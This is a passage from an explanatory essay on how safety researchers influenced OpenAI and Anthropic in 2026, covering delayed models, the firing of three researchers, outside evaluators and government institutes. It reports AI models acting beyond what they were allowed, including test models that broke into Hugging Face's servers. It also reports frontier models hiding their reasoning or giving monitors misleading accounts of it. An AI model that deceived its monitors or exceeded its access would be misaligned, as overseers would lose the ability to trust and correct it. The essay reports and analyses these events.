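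The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety staff had influence. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Whereas OpenAI delayed GPT-2 in 2019 over what people would do with it, its concern this time was the model's own behaviour, which is the problem alignment researchers had joined the lab to work on. The delay was short, however, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

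The pauses are weaker evidence, because security failures prompted them and OpenAI had other reasons to look careful. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to reassure governments as well as investors. But its employees were also pressing for caution. A petition called "Pacing the Frontier" gathered 394 signatures from OpenAI staff. Altman told employees in September that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) links this change to employee resignations, warnings from former researchers and the security incidents. OpenAI could have responded to the incidents by quietly fixing the faults, so the staff probably made some difference.

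OpenAI also changed its rules. For Astra, it introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before more staff can use it, according to Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. In late September it proposed that no advanced reinforcement learning run should continue without safety documentation. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that such arguments can't yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

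In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. Advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

These rules give safety staff more chances to object, but not the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice. A board committee chaired by Kolter oversees those decisions, and OpenAI has said the committee can delay a release.

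Safety researchers founded Anthropic and still run it, but that did not make it the first lab to pause. In August, while OpenAI was slowing Astra, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Anthropic's models may have been safer than OpenAI's, or its leaders may have trusted their safeguards more than OpenAI's leaders trusted theirs.

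### Three researchers dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing" used in the staff petition.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It did not say publicly what the information was. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed over how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and said talking to it was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable, and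 believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues said they had followed the company's working norms at the time and denied leaking to the press. They worried most about the colleagues they had left behind. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month could get someone dismissed the next, nobody would know what was safe to say to an outside expert. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

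Outsiders can't tell who is right about the rules. A company whose models can break into other companies' servers has good reasons to control what its staff share. But the researchers' warning applies whether or not they broke a rule, because employees who see colleagues dismissed without a clear public explanation are likely to share less with outside evaluators, even when sharing is allowed.

### Standing, careers and dependence

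When Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, many of his colleagues doubted that anyone could do concrete safety work yet. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for "extreme caution", and the company's official position was that meeting safety standards should come before faster progress. Evan Hubinger had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, where he led alignment science. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that when his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned that month and wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", Hubinger publicly agreed. In 2016, a machine learning researcher might have feared that saying this would make them look unserious.

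Safety researchers inside labs deserve some of the credit, since they produced much of the evidence that models misbehave. The models' behavior itself probably persuaded more people. Lehane says the recent jump in capabilities is why OpenAI now supports some California bills that it had previously declined to endorse.

The careers of the three dismissed researchers show that there are now many routes into the field. Korbak wrote a PhD on training language models to follow human preferences and worked at Anthropic before OpenAI. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 and led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. People with such experience can find another job, which makes it easier for them to object or resign.

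But working for a company gives researchers reasons to stay quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. Shares still tie employees' wealth to the company's success. Teams also depend on their employer for computing power, and the superalignment team could do little when it did not get enough.

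Coxon worried that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, could eventually push even a careful lab to take greater risks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He was careful not to accuse Anthropic of cutting corners. An episode from early 2026 supports his concern. After a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, the American defence department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported. When safety staff persuade their company to refuse a request, the only effect may be that a rival gets the business.

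### From the funder to Anthropic

Two of Open Philanthropy's best-known thinkers on AI risk moved to Anthropic in 2025. One was Holden Karnofsky, who had directed its money towards machine learning in 2016. He told 80,000 Hours that October that he moved because he thought there was now much practical work to do on AI risk. He believed a careful lab could find safety measures that companies could use while staying competitive, and that other labs could then copy them. He did not think Anthropic would achieve much by slowing down alone, because too many other developers wanted to go fast. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he was not a disinterested judge of the company.

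Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written long reports on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, followed in November to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. In "Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic", he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that no private company, including Anthropic, should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. But he thought someone would decide what values to give these systems in any case, and that he could help them do it well.

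Amodei had joined OpenAI in 2016 on the same reasoning, but Carlsmith was much more pessimistic about the result. Critics of lab jobs reply that talented people make a company stronger and more respectable whatever they think of it, as Hoffman had said of the grant to OpenAI. They also argue that the field loses independent judges. Karnofsky and Carlsmith had spent years assessing AI companies from outside before going to work for one.

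Karnofsky's plan relies on other labs copying Anthropic, which they have done to some extent. After Anthropic published its policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks for testing models for dangerous abilities. But Anthropic has since dropped its promise to hold back a model unilaterally, so testing has spread without a commitment to stop.

### Outside evaluators and government institutes

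Some early advocates of working in labs later took government jobs. Geoffrey Irving went from DeepMind to Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to test advanced models. Christiano, who had argued in 2018 that alignment specialists should help build the most capable systems, became head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to new models before release.

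Private evaluators have grown too. ARC had only limited access when it tested GPT-4 in 2023. By 2026 its offshoot METR was investigating a security incident for OpenAI and publishing a detailed report on it. In November OpenAI began letting staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and monitoring on site. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangement has rules for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. Clear rules for contact with employees were overdue, since OpenAI had dismissed Korbak six weeks earlier, by his account over how he talked to METR.

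On-site access weakens the old argument that a researcher must join a lab to study its best models. It also leaves the evaluators dependent on the company, which chooses whom to admit and can end a pilot. Legal duties would be harder to withdraw. OpenAI already publishes an account of how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and it has supported a Californian bill that would have the state approve independent organisations to assess AI risks.

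Evaluators can also criticize a lab without risking their jobs. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C overall for their safety policies and practices, and gave both a D+ for their handling of existential risk, the subject that had brought most early safety researchers to the labs.

### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

In late November, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates. Some of the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies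 to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) had already described similar fears among employees, drawn from a report that the American government had commissioned. The sources in 2026 were anonymous, and people who are alarmed may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But Hubinger, Coxon and Marks had said much the same under their own names, and Marks added that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

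The doubts bear on the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano had hoped that people could use each generation of AI to supervise the next. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of failure. It has not fully happened yet, since the researchers caught the models hiding their reasoning. Still, people with access to the best models and strong professional reasons to believe in their own methods were unsure those methods would last.

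The original case for working inside labs also overlooked harm that occurs before a model is released. Most people who made it expected the critical decision to be whether to release a dangerous system, which safety staff could advise against. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Some employees now favour keeping the strongest models for internal use only, and Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". To prevent harm before release, safety staff would need a say over what a company trains and how it uses its own models. If the company never released those models, hardly anyone outside it could check whether safety staff had that say.
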